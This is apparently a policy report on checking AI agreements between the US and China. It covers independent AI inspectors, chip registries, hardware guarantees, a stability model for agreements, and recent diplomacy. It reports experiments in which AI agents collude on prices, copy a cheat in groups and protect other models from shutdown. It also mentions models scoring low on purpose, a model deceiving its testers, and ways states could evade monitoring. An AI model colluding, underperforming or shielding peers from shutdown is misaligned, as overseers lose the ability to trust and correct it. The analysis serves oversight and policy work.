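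Training AI systems differently would reduce the flaws they share. A developer would have to avoid distilling its rivals' models, use different data where it could, and perhaps choose a different training method. Developers that are behind would lose an inexpensive way to catch up, and some might end up with weaker models.

Weaker systems with more independent errors could be better for inspection. If two systems each miss 20% of violations and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4% of violations, compared with 5% for the five stronger systems with the shared flaw. A government that wants a second opinion may therefore get more from a mediocre model with unusual training than from another leading model that resembles its own.

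The enclaves also need different overseers. If they all used the same tests or hired the same evaluator, one mistake could leave the same problem undetected in every system. Enclave staff should be able to report a violation without permission from the company or government that caused it, and somebody must be able to act on the report. Vaid cites a case in which agents reported a cheat to their group but could not stop it from spreading.

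More inspectors also raise more false alarms. If five independent systems each wrongly report a violation 2% of the time, at least one will do so about 10% of the time. Requiring two reports before acting would cut the false alarm rate to 0.4%. If each system caught 90% of real violations, this rule would miss only about one in 2,000. But if the systems share flaws, two reports may reflect the same mistake, which would be dangerous if a government were using them to decide whether to sabotage a rival's data centre.

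### Which findings apply to stronger models?

The evidence on shared errors is the most likely to apply to stronger models, because models' errors have overlapped more as the models have become more accurate. Stronger models will make fewer mistakes overall, but people will find the remaining ones harder to notice. Developers could reverse the trend toward shared errors by training their models differently, though they have little commercial reason to.

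The exact rates of cheating and collusion will probably differ in other models. Lee used each developer's cheapest model with reasoning at its lowest setting. A more capable seller might be better at keeping prices high, or might realize that undercutting is profitable. The large differences among models in Vaid's experiments suggest that training affects how readily they copy a cheat, so a future Claude may be less resistant than Opus 5.5, and a future OpenAI model may copy cheats less readily than the ones tested.

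Vaid's results do support the more general conclusion that an agent that follows the rules when tested alone may break them in a group, so safety tests on single models can miss the problem. This seems likely to remain true of stronger systems, especially if they pay closer attention to what other systems do.

None of these experiments tests Yudkowsky's central claim. The pricing agents did not negotiate a bargain against humanity, and the models that protected others from shutdown may not have done so in exchange for anything. Drexler's claim is also untested for systems that understand people's precautions better than people do. If future systems could inspect each other's weights or prove to each other how they would act, *q* in the earlier example could rise towards 1, and adding more enclaves would protect people much less.

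## What could hold each party to its share?

Rivals could hold one another to agreed shares of compute if they could detect cheating quickly and if each would rather avoid a race than try to win one. The tools for detecting cheating are only partly ready, and the United States and China have not agreed on any shares.

Satellites cannot show what a data centre's chips are doing, and inspectors who read the code would learn the owner's secrets. A hardware-enabled guarantee, a mechanism built into a chip that proves or limits what its owner does with it, could avoid both problems. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a case with a second, smaller processor that monitors everything going in and out. This guarantee processor could sign a statement that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount or how the model works. For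 a training run on thousands of chips, the guarantee processors could combine their records. If someone opened a case, the device would erase the secret key it uses for signing. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

### Seven ways to keep a balance

Such chips are useful only if the parties know what they want to limit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes seven options, which states could combine.

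| Option | What it would stop | What could still upset the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the computing, data or size of each model | One side pulling ahead by training ever larger models | Better algorithms, which the side with more chips would find faster |
| Limit each side's total compute | One side running far more AI workers and experiments | More efficient models on the same chips |
| Limit measured ability | Models that score above an agreed level | Models that score low on purpose, and wider use of permitted models |
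| Share the leading models | One side keeping the best model to itself | Unequal numbers of chips to run it on |
| Give each side a veto | Training or expansion that a rival considers dangerous | Chips outside the veto system, and blackmail |
| Run one joint project | A race between national projects | Secret projects elsewhere |
| Limit military forces | A massive build-up of drones or similar weapons | Cyberattacks, better strategy, persuasion and faster economic growth |

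Limits on training are among the easiest to check, but they are weak on their own. Suppose the United States and China accepted the same ceiling on any single training run. The United States would still have about seven times as much compute and could use what it didn't need for training to run experiments. By the square-root estimate, its research would be about 2.6 times as fast as China's.

A limit on total compute would close that gap. It would require good records of who makes and buys chips, but no special chips. But if costs kept falling at their recent rate, a party whose models were six months ahead in efficiency could do about 3.6 times as much work with the same hardware.

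Limits on the measured abilities of AI systems come closest to restricting what rivals fear. But they depend on tests that a determined developer cannot fool, and Petrie and colleagues consider creating such tests a very difficult unsolved problem.

Under the sharing option, the leader could not take its model back once the model was on the rival's secured chips. The rival might pay a market price for it. In principle, chips could block a new model from running until the other side had received it, but this would probably require a trusted third party to oversee the exchange. Aarne and Petrie think governments would more likely enforce sharing by ordinary political means.

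A veto could work through operating licences. Each bloc's chips would need regular approval from the other bloc to keep running, so either could shut down much of the other's compute. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use this power often. They see the veto as a gentler version of deterrence by sabotage, in which the threat of a shutdown gives the weaker side enough leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. A veto limited to new kinds of training runs would be less disruptive than one that could also switch off a hospital's AI system, but it would be harder to build.

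Limits on total compute would even out the parties' chips, and sharing models would even out what runs on them, so each measure would fill the other's biggest gap. Together, they would also require the leader to give up the most.

### A smaller promise

A leading state could instead promise to respect its rivals' sovereignty, however far ahead it gets. Aarne and Petrie describe two versions of this promise. The leader could promise not to develop anything that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons of other kinds. The second version would also protect countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally.

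The leading state, which on today's figures is the United States, would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee to a balance, because the guarantee would let it keep most of the economic benefits of its lead. China would have more reason to insist on a balance, and to do so while it still has the economic and military strength to bargain.

Nobody can list in advance every technology that might defeat a nuclear deterrent. The weaker side could watch for a large missile defence system, but a new way to find submarines might begin as ordinary ocean research. To be certain of noticing such work, the weaker side might have to monitor the leader's entire research system. This creates a commitment problem, because if the leader discovered something dangerous years later, the weaker side would be too far behind to hold it to its promise.

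Checking a promise not to deploy offensive weapons is hard too. A secured chip might prove that a drone's software refuses to attack, but defence can also require attacks, such as strikes on airfields in enemy territory. The chip would also have to stay in the drone during a war, when its owner would most want to replace it. Aarne and Petrie rank defence-only weapons among their most speculative ideas.

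A sovereignty guarantee is easier for a leader to sign, and a balance is easier for a rival to believe.

### When does cheating pay?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to test whether two rivals would keep an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each side. Winning a race is worth *W*, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *P*. If one side cheats, the other starts racing as soon as it finds out. If there is no catastrophe, the side that cheated first wins with probability *q*. Cheating does not pay as long as

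*W*(1 − *P*)*q* < 1

If *W* is 1.5 and *P* is 0.1, the agreement holds when *q* is below 0.74. If *W* rises to 2, *q* must be below 0.56. Faster detection lowers *q* by shortening the cheater's head start, but only to about 0.5 when the parties are equals. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, the agreement would therefore fail even with instant detection if winning were worth more than about 2.2 times as much as the balance.

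So the result depends heavily on *W*. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. A government that cared only about keeping its present position would have a *W* near 1, while one that valued every extra resource equally might have a *W* between 2 and 10. Aarne and Petrie's 10% risk of catastrophe is roughly in line with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers. The median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and an uncontrolled race would presumably be riskier than the average future. But the model depends on the risk that governments believe in, which may be lower.

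The analysis mistakenly states that an agreement holds for any value of *q* if *P* is above 1/*W*, but the inequality gives 1 − 1/*W*. The two thresholds are equal when *W* is 2. When *W* is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33% rather than 67%, so agreements are safer than the original figure implies. When *W* is 4, the correct threshold is 75% rather than 25%, so agreements are much less safe. With a *W* of 4 and a 30% risk of catastrophe, a side would cheat even if its chance of winning were only 40%.

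The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is unrealistic. If losing is worth *L*, the condition becomes

(1 − *P*)(*qW* + (1 − *q*)*L*) < 1

The gamble is more attractive if a country could tolerate defeat. With *W* at 1.5 and *P* at 0.1, the limit on *q* falls from 0.74 to about 0.68 if *L* is 0.3, and to 0.57 if *L* is 0.6.

Each side may also doubt that the other is complying. Suppose both have an even chance of winning if they both cheat, and *W*, *P* and *L* are 1.5, 0.1 and 0. If *q* is 0.7, the agreement passes the original test, but a side should keep to it only if it is at least 83% sure that its rival will too. If faster detection lowers *q* to 0.6, it needs to be only 42% sure. Good monitoring is therefore valuable even when nobody is cheating, because a side that doubts its rival needs less trust to stay in the agreement.

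An agreement is harder to reach when one side is already ahead. Suppose the leader would win an open race 80% of the time, with *W* at 2, *P* at 0.1 and *L* at 0. Racing is worth 1.44 to the leader and 0.36 to its rival, so the leader would reject an equal agreement worth 1 to each. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions. If the two sides could divide the total value of 2 freely, a split of 1.5 for the leader and 0.5 for its rival would leave both better off than racing.

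That split must also give each side enough that it would not gain by cheating first. If a head start added 5 percentage points to either side's chance of winning, the leader would need at least 1.53 and its rival at least 0.45. Those shares add up to 1.98, just within the agreement's total value, so a deal is possible. If a head start added 10 points, they would need at least 1.62 and 0.54, which together exceed that total, so no division would hold.

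### Finding hidden chips

The parties could keep any head start short only if they knew where the chips were. Aarne and Petrie propose an international registry of AI chips, data centres, chip factories and some chipmaking machines. Inspectors would make random visits to check that owners still had their registered chips and had not opened the cases. They would also look for undeclared clusters in data centres and unregistered chips on factory lines.

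The registry would begin with a census of existing chips, based largely on manufacturers' records. The census could cover a high share of chips because a few companies own most of them, but it would not be complete, since a government could press its companies to falsify their records. Gaming chips could probably be left out, because a state that bought enough of them to matter would attract attention.

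Location checks could cover the time between inspections. A trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could use this method to confirm that a chip was not in mainland China. A slow reply proves less, because a busy network can also cause a delay. Location checks also don't show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Johor and they would still pass.

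A state might also alter chips at the factory, before anyone registered them. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in 1,000 in great detail, including imaging its circuits. If *n* devices in the production run are altered, the chance of testing at least one of them is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of catching at least one altered device is 63% if there are 1,000 of them and more than 99% if there are 5,000, but only 1% if there are 10. If the test recognised an altered device just half the time, the chance for 1,000 would fall to 39%. Sampling therefore protects well against a large secret cluster but poorly against the theft of a model, for which one compromised device may be enough.

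The hardest cases are chips reported missing. Honest owners lose some chips to faults, theft and bad record-keeping, so a government could move others to a secret site and report them lost. At the same rate of loss, a country with more chips could hide more of them. If 1% disappeared each year, a country with 2 million chips could hide 20,000, and one with 14 million could hide 140,000.

Aarne and Petrie suggest sending broken devices to a trusted facility for destruction, keeping logs of when each device was off, and watching clusters with tamper-resistant cameras. If chips needed a regularly renewed licence to run, a government could also prove that it had stopped renewing the licences of missing chips.

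Nanos and colleagues find that the countries supplying AI processors already ship significantly more of them than data centres outside China report having. Smuggling explains part of the gap, but some of the chips are probably waiting to be installed, and a registry would have to distinguish these from smuggled chips.

National intelligence agencies could still help by watching for researchers who suddenly stop publishing, companies that look like fronts, or factories that use far more electricity than their products require.

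### How much of this is ready?

Some of the components already exist. Nvidia sells AI chips with confidential computing, which encrypts data in hardware and can verify some facts about what a chip is running. When Petrie and colleagues reviewed the technology in April 2025, it did not yet work across several Nvidia chips at once, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would support this. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of their full design was feasible, but expected early versions to compromise on security.

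The sealed case is probably the weakest part. Existing products mostly protect against criminals and careless staff. To support a guarantee between great powers, the case would have to withstand a government laboratory that had the chip and as much time as it needed. Aarne and Petrie think this may require new tamper protection that rivals design together.

Each bloc would also worry about hidden back doors. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any. To reduce this worry, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor for every device. The device would lock if the two processors disagreed, so neither bloc could secretly change the result alone. Both blocs would still have to trust the outer case, or put one bloc's case inside the other's.

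Location checks are much closer to general use, and the US Congress may soon require them or something similar. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop the smuggling of exported AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' questions about it.

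The bill may be weaker than its name suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including timed signals and "periodic" inspections. The department would have up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman argues that inspections should be random, because an owner who knows the date can move the evidence. The criticism is sound, but the department could still choose random visits or timed signals.

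By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval they needed from congressional leaders, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Another of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series for at least 18 months. Beijing had already denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

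The Chip Security Act would help the US government hold other countries to the limits it sets for them. The act covers only chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, so it would not verify anything about the 72% of the world's AI compute that is in the United States. A mutual agreement would need the same checks on chips in the United States as on chips abroad.

### Should a chip report or refuse?

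A guarantee processor could either report what a chip is doing or block forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie compare agreements based on each approach.

If the chips only report, every state keeps full use of its hardware. A state that breaks the rules or stops reporting faces retaliation. Its rivals can start racing as soon as they notice, so cheating gains it little and *q* stays near 0.5. But the agreement could collapse quickly, because all sides would still have their chips and could begin the training runs they had agreed were too dangerous within days.

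If the chips enforce the rules, no state can quickly leave the agreement. The chips would accept new rules only if an agreed group of states had digitally signed them. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, and a chip without valid rules would stop working. A state with its own chip factories could leave by making unrestricted chips, but other states would have time to notice and respond.

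Enforcement could fail on one side only. If a state secretly found a software flaw that freed all its chips from the limits at once, its rivals would still be bound and might need months to unlock their own. The state could also refuse to sign the next set of rules, which would shut down its rivals' chips when the old set expired. A majority of the signatories could have the power to extend the old rules to prevent this, but a group that had agreed to stricter rules could then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

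The stability model gives an estimate of how tempting it would be to look for a flaw. Suppose *W* is 1.5, *P* is 0.1, and a state that found a flaw would win 90% of the time. Using the flaw would be worth about 1.22, compared with 1 for staying in the agreement. If rivals discovered the search first, the agreement would collapse into an even race worth 0.68. Searching would therefore be worthwhile if success were at least one and a half times as likely as discovery. A few engineers studying a chip are much harder to discover than a secret data centre.

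Aarne and Petrie conclude that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable, except where a few hours of rule-breaking could be decisive, which they consider implausible at present. Their conclusion seems right as long as a dangerous lead takes months to build. States could still use chips to enforce a few narrow rules, such as keeping a model's weights on approved devices, and rely on verification for the rest. A flaw in one of those rules would do less damage than a flaw in a system that governed all AI development.

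### Who holds the off-switch?

States could also share power over chips without dividing the chips themselves. Multi-sovereign deterrence, a design from 2026, would move most advanced chips to a few sites under an international organisation. The organisation would develop AI, monitor how members used it and cut off those that broke the rules. As a check on the organisation, about 30% of the member states could together shut down compute remotely. If that failed, states with the military means could attack the sites, which would be far from cities. Countries would later regain more control over the chips that run finished models, perhaps with quotas that reflected population and need.

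The number of members needed to order a shutdown matters a good deal. Suppose each of ten members independently has a 10% chance a year of wrongly wanting one. The chance of a mistaken shutdown would be 65% a year if any one member could order it, but 7% if three had to agree. In a real emergency, it would also be far easier to get three members to agree than all ten. But members' mistakes would not be independent if they relied on the same intelligence or the same AI system, and three allies could threaten a shutdown to extract concessions on other issues.

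Under this design, a host could seize a site before anyone else could reach it. The 1946 atomic plan guarded against this by spreading its plants widely. With only a few sites, protection would depend on an off-switch that the host could not disable.

Setting up this scheme would also be dangerous. Europe, or any other willing group of countries, would have to press the leading powers to join, partly by announcing in advance what would make it intervene. That threat could get the United States and China to negotiate, or it could start the conflict the scheme is supposed to prevent. Mutual vetoes over chips would give weaker states some of the same leverage without requiring everyone's compute to be moved first, so they seem a more realistic first step.

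### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two sides, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, though Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, notes that the Chinese statement gave few details.

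US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US-China talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the planned AI incident channel or what would happen after a warning, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

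Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington moved to restrict China's remote access to AI chips. According to Bessent, they agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. He added that this had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. It is broader than the November 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is no easier to verify.

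None of these agreements limits anyone's compute. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Their positions fit their shares of compute, since the country with more chips has more to lose from a common limit. The disputes over AI chips and export controls also remain open, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), and the two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

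Verification could still start on a small scale with the incident channel. Suppose an American laboratory found that its model had tried to deceive its testers, and the US government warned China. Chinese officials might suspect a trick to slow down their country's developers. Aarne and Petrie suggest that secured chips could support such a warning with records of what happened during training or testing. This might take only a few secured chips in one laboratory, and neither country would have to accept a limit on its compute first.
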